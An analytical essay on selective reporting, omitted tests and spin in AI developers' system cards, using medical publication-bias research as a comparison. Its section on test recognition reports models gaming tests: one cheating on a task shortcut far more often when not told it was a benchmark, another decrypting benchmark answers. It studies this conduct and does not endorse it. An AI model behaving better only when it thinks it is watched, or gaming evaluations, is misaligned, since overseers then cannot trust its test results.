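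Publication bias can decrease over time. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison for 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%). By the update's count, they had accurately reported only 11% of the non-positive trials of the older drugs. Turner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to rules requiring companies to register trials and report results, though they think public attention might have brought an improvement anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished. Turner and colleagues sorted trials only into positive and not positive, so their results do not show whether journals now present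 questionable trials as questionable.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests for a dangerous capability. Ten rule the capability out, two rule it in and eight are inconclusive. The developer publishes all the conclusive results but only two of the eight inconclusive ones. Readers then see 14 results, 10 of which rule the capability out, so that share rises from 50% to 71% even though no published result is false. The table shows the effect of other ways of handling the eight inconclusive results.

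| Treatment of the 8 inconclusive results | Tests shown | Ruled out | Inconclusive | Ruled in | Share ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| Publish a quarter | 14 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 71% |
| Publish none | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 83% |
| Omit half, report half as "ruled out" | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Report all as "ruled out" | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90% |

The fourth row follows the fate of the questionable antidepressant trials, half of them missing and half relabelled as successes.

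When the developer only omits unclear results, the share of tests that rule the capability in also rises, from 10% to 14% in the second row, and clean results still outnumber dangerous ones by five to one. Omission therefore makes readers too certain without necessarily making them too reassured. Relabelling, by contrast, makes the results look safer, with clean results outnumbering dangerous ones by nine to one in the last row.

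Readers cannot detect the omission by looking at the published results, because another developer might have run only 14 tests and obtained exactly the results in the second row. To tell the two cases apart, readers would need to know how many tests each developer had planned or run.

The share of clean results is also a crude measure of the harm from selective reporting. A review of antidepressants averages over many trials, so one missing trial usually changes little. But a decision about a capability threshold may depend on one or two of the most realistic tests, and if one of those is missing, 19 other tests may not make up for it.

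### How far the analogy holds

One objection to applying this research to AI is that developers usually welcome a null result, so their incentives point the other way. The 94% from the antidepressant study doesn't show that developers exaggerate danger, and simply reversing it wouldn't give an estimate of how far they exaggerate safety.

Still, authors may be biased toward whatever result they want, rather than toward positive results as such. Non-inferiority trials can help test this, because their investigators hope to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than the standard one. In *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) examined 52 cancer trials that had failed to show this. They found spin in 39 of the reports (75%). In eight, the abstract's conclusion recommended the treatment for clinical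 use without mentioning that the trial had missed its goal. Ito and colleagues note that spin was more common here than in earlier reviews of cancer trials that set out to show a benefit, although definitions differed between the reviews.

Research on drug side effects is an even closer comparison to AI safety evaluation, since a company looking for harm hopes to find none. The 2022 antidepressant update mentions earlier work in which Turner and colleagues found that articles about the older drugs often reported serious adverse events incompletely and inconsistently with the FDA's files. This is probably a better guide to capability testing than the findings on whether the drugs worked. The comparison is still imperfect, because an AI developer can gain from showing that its model is powerful, while a drug company rarely gains from a side effect.

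A second difference is that a developer is author, sponsor and publisher at once. No editor can reject an unclear result as dull, and reporting one takes a paragraph in a system card rather than months of work on an article. Omission should therefore be less common than in TESS, where researchers never wrote up 65% of their null results. Spin may be the greater risk, because no editor or independent referee has to approve the wording. Journals are imperfect safeguards, however. Many of the articles with spin had presumably passed peer review, and the journals in the COMPare study did not enforce guidelines they had publicly endorsed.

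System cards also combine many tests into one verdict, which journal articles seldom do. The 2022 update describes a case that shows the risk. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had each failed on the primary outcome. Their results appeared only in a joint article, which pooled the patients and accounted for dropouts with a different method from the one planned. The pooled result was statistically significant, but Turner and colleagues calculated that it would not have been under the planned method. The abstract highlighted the significant result, and the article first mentioned the two failures on the fifth page of its results section.

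The medical evidence does not support a general rule that companies report less honestly than academics. In the study by Ito and colleagues, the odds of spin were about five times as high in trials without commercial funding, although the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 22). *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a systematic review of trials that ethics committees had approved, found that companies failed to register about 8% of their trials properly, compared with about a quarter of trials without industry sponsors. Among trials with no journal article, companies had posted results in a registry for 63%, and other sponsors for 2%. Drug companies work under reporting laws and a regulator that sees their data, which may be why they do better on these measures. AI developers have had much less of that kind of pressure, so the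 medical evidence cannot show whether they report honestly.

The greatest obstacle to measuring selective reporting in AI is the lack of a public register of planned tests. Turner and colleagues could check published results against the FDA's files, Franco and colleagues against the TESS archive, and Goldacre and colleagues against protocols and registry entries. OpenAI says it sets its pass marks beforehand, but outsiders have no public, dated record to check this against. The FDA saw all the antidepressant trials even when doctors did not. With AI models, often only the developer has the full set of results, so most governments and customers, like those doctors, see only part of it.

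Without such a register, nobody can calculate what share of capability tests goes unreported or how often developers change a pass mark after seeing the score. Spin is easier to study because Boutron's method requires only the document.

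## Tests and conditions left out of system cards

A system card can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. The developer may never have run an important test, may have run it and left out the result, or may have reported only one version of it. Readers need information from outside the card to notice these gaps.

An omission does little harm if the developer announces it, because readers can then allow for the gap. Anthropic left an image-and-text benchmark called MMMU-Pro out of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, because it could not resolve concerns that the model had seen the questions in training, according to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the card. Google DeepMind similarly ran five tasks from a benchmark of AI research skills on Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out two because they raised security concerns about internet access, according to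 a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The same comparison notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones.

### An audit of three system cards

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues measured how much three developers disclosed about their chemical and biological question benchmarks. They compared the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting checklist that McCaslin and colleagues had proposed that summer. For most benchmarks, two analysts separately judged whether the card satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. Only one analyst made this first assessment of the Gemini card because they ran short of time. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority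 vote. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

The number of criteria varies by benchmark because some apply only to certain designs, such as tests with human graders.

| System card | Benchmark | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Published lab protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-documented benchmark | 11 of 23 |
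| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also recorded how well the best of the three cards treated each criterion. By that measure, developers had at least partially satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria and fully satisfied 8. Much of what any one card left out was therefore the kind of detail that a competitor had already published. For example, all three companies used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

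No card satisfied the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: an example question, a full description of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. The last is the most serious gap for anyone judging a verdict. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine the results, and OpenAI set its pass marks internally. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk. Developers could still change their minds as they learned more.

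Developers could share example questions more easily than elicitation methods. Anthropic described its private 33-question bioweapons benchmark as covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", which does not specify whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. One sample question with the sensitive words removed would have made this clear, and OpenAI had published a redacted example like this in 2024. Developers have better reasons to keep elicitation methods private, since the details could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues propose that developers show the full method to an independent party that can vouch for it publicly.

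On the virology test, o3 and o1 both scored 59% in the single-answer format, but in SecureBio's harder format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If SecureBio asked the 322 questions that OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra, two equally good models would differ by nine points or more only about 2% of the time, so o3 was probably better than o1 in a way the single-answer format did not reveal.

OpenAI wasn't obviously hiding anything, though. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the o3 card came out. For a different benchmark, on published lab protocols, OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers. But it did not warn in the card that the easier virology format might be too easy to separate the two models.

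The Gemini 2.5 Pro card left out the human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues point out that a score below expert level is a natural basis for ruling out a danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the experts or better on all six tests, so its scores gave no such basis, but readers could not see this without the missing scores.

The audit covered only benchmarks, so it does not show how well the same companies reported red-teaming or human uplift trials. It also covered only three cards, all from companies that disclosed more than most. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

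### Strong scores without an explanation

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a broader complaint about the same generation of cards in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argues that developers published strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the two were connected.

OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. Of the four tests it reported, o3 did well on one that OpenAI called nearly saturated, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why the model was below the High threshold or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages of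 an attack, but it gave detailed results only for six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its bioweapons threshold but that Opus 4 might not be. It mostly did not explain what its pass marks meant or which tests it had based these conclusions on.

The cybersecurity sections had similar problems. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 performed "generally higher" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already broken into two of the three, so a higher score would be at or near perfect, yet Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's cyber scores low enough to suggest safety, although the company gave no threshold for those tests either.

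Stein-Perlman also collected cases where the conditions of a test changed its result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Both scores are correct, but the first alone makes the model look much less capable. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, one result rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model was not dangerous, but its tests had not established that. Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large the effect can be but don't indicate how often it occurs.

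One reader defended the developers' high bar, arguing that the tests don't require long memory or continuous learning, which both matter in real work, so a model could score well and still be of little use to an attacker. But the reader didn't understand why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. Another reader disagreed, saying that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown security flaws and that any failure to show this was due to testers' lack of skill.

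The defence of the high bar may well be correct, and it fits the general point that a high benchmark score is ambiguous. But a reader offered that defence, and the company could have included it in the system card. Stein-Perlman accepts that some of the unexplained decisions might have been justified. The critique therefore establishes that verdicts were published without reasons, which is a weaker charge than that they were wrong.

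### Results with and without safeguards

A model's refusals can make it look less capable than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions on a test but refuses 60% of all questions at random. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 32%. Someone who gets past the refusals with a prompt, retrains the model, or steals its weights (the numbers that define it) will have a model that scores 80%.

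Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results indicate how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the later ones indicate whether the safeguards work. Few companies had published both. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and published nothing on how well the safeguards worked. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta stated that it had not detected meaningful help to malicious users and gave little other detail. The lack of detail matters more for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can try to train the safeguards away.

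Bowen and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried the two measurements on four models. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge by asking chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often the model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
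|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 knows far more chemistry than Gemini 1.5 Pro and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed, but the two look about equally safe if only refusals are measured. If only knowledge is measured, o1 looks the same as GPT-4o, which answered half of the dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues call this comparison a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

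Safeguards also complicate ordinary benchmarks. Those in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, routed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and included Opus's answers in Fable's score. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores so that readers could see the difference.

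In September, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.1 with weaker ones, and put both in the same benchmark table. The blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Terminal-Bench measures usefulness, so this comparison doesn't settle any question about danger, but it suggests that publishing results for two conditions side by side is not much of a burden.

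### What later cards changed

Developers have closed some of these gaps since 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a pass mark for each biology benchmark and a second score with refusals counted as correct. Anthropic tested the agentic behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. It also used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to measure skill at covert influence campaigns.

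Anthropic also explained that it concluded Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Readers can dispute a reason like this, and Stein-Perlman had found few such reasons in the 2025 cards.

Developers still rarely specify in system cards which results would change their safety verdicts. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged it to be below the CB-2 threshold. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two of the scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished within the 16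 hours allowed. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's verdict but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Readers cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 days, or a feasibility score of 5 for one report, should have changed the verdict.

Testers do sometimes publish inconclusive results. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did so well that METR (2026) reported it could not establish a bound and would need to develop more hard tasks to do so from capability testing alone. METR relied on other evidence to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

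Cards have also become long, but they are still hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 cards and their supporting documents. Some developers report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may choose different questions, tools or levels of effort, so a reader who overlooks the difference may draw the wrong conclusion from two accurate scores.

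### Test recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2

A developer can also publish a measurement but leave out what readers need to interpret it. Anthropic audits its models by placing them in simulated situations that might provoke bad behaviour. It then examines the model's internal states for signs that the model treats the situation as a test, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the model's recognition of a test appears connected to a concrete choice it made.

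Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. By Anthropic's definition, a score in this range means that recognising the evaluation shaped a choice the model made. The system card doesn't show whether those choices became better or worse. Three days after the release, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card contains little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect on the model's behaviour.

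The missing estimate could change how reassuring the audit is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts. If recognising a test has no effect on misconduct, 2% is a fair estimate for similar situations in real use. If recognition prevents all misconduct, every bad case came from the 57% of transcripts without recognition, and the rate there is 3.5%. This modest correction assumes that the model recognises tests at random. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on Mythos Preview, reports that clear cases appeared mainly in certain kinds of scenario, including the most extreme ones. If the model recognises the tests most likely to lead to misconduct, the remaining transcripts contain few such situations, and the true rate in them could be much higher than 3.5%.

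Outsiders have begun to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a task with a tempting shortcut to Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording with the strongest effect, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work that out. Still, the drop is large enough that Anthropic's audit figures are hard to interpret without a similar measurement.

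Researchers have also edited a model's reasoning directly, in an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The model's covert behaviour increased when they removed passages in which it reasoned about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages into other transcripts. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has a section on suppressing the model's internal recognition of tests, which makes the gap in the 5.2 card more surprising.

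Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Recognition can also inflate a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified that it was taking a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. Readers therefore can't tell from the recognition rate alone in which direction to correct a result.

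Anthropic at least measured how often its models recognise tests, and acknowledged that this recognition reduces confidence in the results. The 43% that cheema criticises is known only because Anthropic looked for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe". Other companies' models also recognise tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of openly stated recognition Apollo had seen.

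### What outsiders cannot count

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers models from 2025 and records which kinds of test each developer mentioned.

| Risk area | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
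| Automation of AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Scheming and misalignment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |

A company can mention a test but disclose little about it. Meta stated that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it disclosed no method or scope. The right-hand column is even harder to interpret, because it would include both a company that ran no tests and a company that ran many and published none. Campsie and colleagues note that xAI has since released its first extensive card, for Grok 4.6.

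Nobody outside a company knows how many tests it ran on a model, but there could be hundreds. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR information about the capabilities of that model and others, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Most of these may measure ordinary usefulness, and METR needed them only to assess the automation of AI research. Even so, if a company has hundreds of scores to choose from, readers can learn little from a table of a few dozen about how it chose them. METR (2026) also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit METR's public summary before METR approved the final text.

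Most of the known omissions come from the companies that publish the most, because critics need a document to work from. Reed and colleagues excluded companies whose cards contained too little information to compare. Stein-Perlman examined mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and cheema could criticise the Mythos 5.2 card only because Anthropic had published an unusual measurement. A simple count of documented omissions would rank DeepSeek's R1 above Claude and GPT, even though Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety tests for R1. Dividing the omissions by the number of published tests would not fix this, because the count would still depend on how hard anyone had looked.

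### Checks that outsiders can make

Researchers can follow each test from one card to the next using a table with a row for every test and a column for every card. Each cell would record the score, version, number of attempts, pass mark, safeguards in place and any caveats. Stein-Perlman found a dropped caveat by following a test in this way. In the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic described its version of LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology, as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the test and did not mention the earlier warning. A search for missing tests alone would not have found this omission, because the test was still included.

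With enough system cards, researchers could check whether developers drop tests more often after an awkward result. If developers dropped tests without regard to results, a test with a score close to the pass mark should be no more likely to disappear than one with a score far below it. Saturation complicates this comparison because it gives developers a good reason to retire a test and also links high scores to disappearance. Researchers would therefore have to separate tests that developers retired with an explanation from tests they dropped without one. The most suspicious case would be a test dropped without explanation after a mid-range score, when a later model might well have failed it.

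Readers should save copies of each system card, because developers revise them. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a list of corrections. One changed the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a simulated business task from "max" to "high". The correction is small, but anyone comparing scores across models would need it because it concerns the conditions of a test.

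Readers can also compare a card with what the developer had planned. Anthropic once intended to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic later gave its models a single attempt. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, which readers can notice and ask about because they have the earlier plan.

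Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks on released models under different conditions, as SecureBio did with o3. They cannot rerun tests whose questions are private, and they usually get a model with its safeguards on, so they may end up measuring its refusals.

None of these methods can find a test that the developer never mentioned. An outside tester with privileged access, such as METR, could compare the scores it received with those in the published card and report how many were missing, without revealing the confidential scores. It would need the developer's agreement to publish that number, which would cover only the tests the developer chose to share.

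## How safety frameworks treat results that fall in between

A developer's decision to disclose an inconclusive result depends partly on what its safety framework requires in response. If the framework requires no action, the developer can report the result as "threshold not reached" without changing any decision. But the developer has to mention the uncertainty when it triggers expensive safeguards, at least to explain their cost.

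### Three decision rules

A developer can wait to add safeguards until tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. This puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects the danger. An inconclusive result then leads to the same decision as one that shows no danger, so the developer has little reason to report it separately or to pay for a better test that can only bring bad news. OpenAI's April 2025 assessment of o3 had this effect. Its headline was only that o3 had not reached the High threshold, although OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of it in biology.

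Under a precautionary rule, the developer adds safeguards unless tests rule the capability out, so an inconclusive result leads to the same decision as a dangerous one. Readers learn about the doubt because it is the reason for the safeguards. But safeguards are expensive, which gives the developer a motive to get rid of the doubt before the decision, for instance by choosing a lenient pass mark or describing a borderline score as a clear pass.

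A developer can also make an overall judgement from everything it knows, including test scores, expert opinion and its own experience with the model. Who bears the burden of proof then depends on what the people judging consider sufficient. They can easily admit doubt, because doing so doesn't trigger any particular action.

The stakes should decide between waiting for proof and taking precautions. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it does. Adding them is worthwhile when

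$$pH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a harm would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards against it, the developer should apply them whenever the probability of that harm is above 5%. Waiting until the developer is 95% sure would make sense only if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm. A weapon that could start a pandemic would do far more harm than the safeguards cost, so precaution is the natural rule for biology.

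### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft than it had used for its previous model. It had designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it could not "clearly rule out" this risk for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model could give such help. It called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. On the same evidence, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 protections.

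This decision is the strongest evidence against the claim that developers hide unclear results. Anthropic published its doubt, based the decision on it and accepted the burden of the extra safeguards. It also published enough numbers for outsiders to see that it could have defended a more convenient conclusion.

| Biology test | Mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
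| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Beats experts on at least 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | One viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
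| Four sets of lab-biology questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average of 25% (± 13) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13), a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic could have cited this result to write "ruled out", since the ratio was below the 2.8 it considered acceptable, but it decided that the result was too close to that limit.

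The statistics support that decision. If the ± figures are 95% margins, a rough interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.4 to 4.4, which includes 2.8. By the same calculation, Sonnet 4's ratio could be as high as 3.0, so the trial would not have ruled out the danger for that model either. If the figures are standard deviations among nine participants, Sonnet 4's upper limit is about 2.5, which is below 2.8, but Opus 4's is still above it.

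The upper mark is harder to interpret. Epoch AI pointed out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%, so no group could reach it unless scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, even a perfect plan would have gained only 0.75. The trial could therefore rule the danger out or leave it open, but perhaps could never confirm it.

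Anthropic discounted both alarming and reassuring results. The virology scores suggested danger, but even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. The bioweapons knowledge score was reassuring, but Anthropic warned that human grading had made it unreliable. Deloitte's specialists also questioned both models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but that both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

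Anthropic applied a more lenient standard to Sonnet 4 than to Opus 4. For Opus 4, it had asked whether the tests ruled the danger out, but for Sonnet 4 it accepted that they had not ruled the danger in. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, inside the middle zone that Anthropic had reserved for results "requiring additional evaluation". Anthropic wrote that the model remained below its rule-in threshold, which is true of any score up to 80%. Its conclusion was still reasonable, because Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the planning trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic disclosed this and planned further tests, which it did not expect to change the outcome.

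Anthropic was also firmer about the next level up, declaring that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, which at the time covered help for experts developing new weapons. One of the three kinds of evidence was a set of "creative biology" questions, on which Opus 4 averaged 45% (± 8) and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41% (± 10). Counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scored 81%. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which attempt was right. It treated the test as only weak evidence, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual gains hide the crossing of an important threshold.

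Anthropic gave its leadership every score that any version of the models had achieved during training, but mostly published the final versions' scores. It also didn't publish the results of a US government agency's nuclear and radiological tests, and it ran no chemical tests of its own. Anthropic had good reasons to keep the nuclear results secret, but the ASL-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and readers could check the verdict only against the biology results.

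### How strong the counter-evidence is

Epoch AI reviewed the biology tests of eight developers and concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 as a precaution. It did not think the tests showed that Opus 4 was dangerous, and it would not have supported a claim that the model had crossed the threshold. In Epoch AI's view, existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they made it too plausible to rule out. Sceptics argue that amateurs would fail for lack of hands-on laboratory skill or equipment, and the tests barely covered either. Epoch AI also had to take much on trust, since Anthropic had not published the rubric for grading the attack plans.

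Anthropic has reported at least one other inconclusive biology result. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures in a real laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference. Anthropic wrote that the pilot provided no strong evidence either way, though a developer could have presented the result as good news. The internet-only participants did so well that Claude had little room to improve on their performance. Anthropic took this as a hint that a lack of laboratory skill might be less of an obstacle than many people think, which makes the result slightly more worrying. It then co-sponsored a larger study.

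A company that presents itself as careful may benefit from a public act of caution, and one decision can't show how developers usually behave. Precaution also creates pressure on other parts of a framework. On 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic published the revision and called it minor. The change may have been sensible, but it shows that a developer committed to acting on doubt can still decide how much it must do.

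### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In practice, OpenAI also makes an overall judgement of what a model can do and takes precautions when that judgement remains uncertain. It did so when it treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and when it paused some internal work with the model because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

"Treated as High" describes a decision about safeguards and leaves open whether the model has the capability. The same is true of OpenAI's conclusion that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology. Readers may take this to mean that tests ruled out the Critical level, but a developer could also write it if it considered that level unlikely and accepted the remaining doubt. Some doubt remained because Astra had come close to the mark on one of the four tests. Doubt was enough to trigger safeguards at the High level but not at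 the Critical one. The much lower scores on the other three tests may justify that difference, but the wording does not show how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", which play the same role as other developers' thresholds, and sets lower alert thresholds on its early-warning tests. A model that passes an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

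An alert lets developers publish a middling score and respond to it with something short of full safeguards, which should make them more willing to report one. However, it measures how close the model is to the capability threshold, not how reliable the test is. If a test is too small or the testers elicit too little of the model's ability, the model may score low and trigger no alert. Google DeepMind stated that the same model did not yet help "consistently or completely" in biology, but the model could still have given a good deal of partial help.

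### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed tests

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and explained what had gone wrong with the old one. It had expected that a model would clearly reach a threshold, and that it would then add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to do the same. Instead, its models entered what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

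Anthropic had solved the problem for its own models by adding safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for proof. But "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for asking competitors or governments to accept similar burdens. This disadvantage of acting on doubt had not been obvious from the Opus 4 decision.

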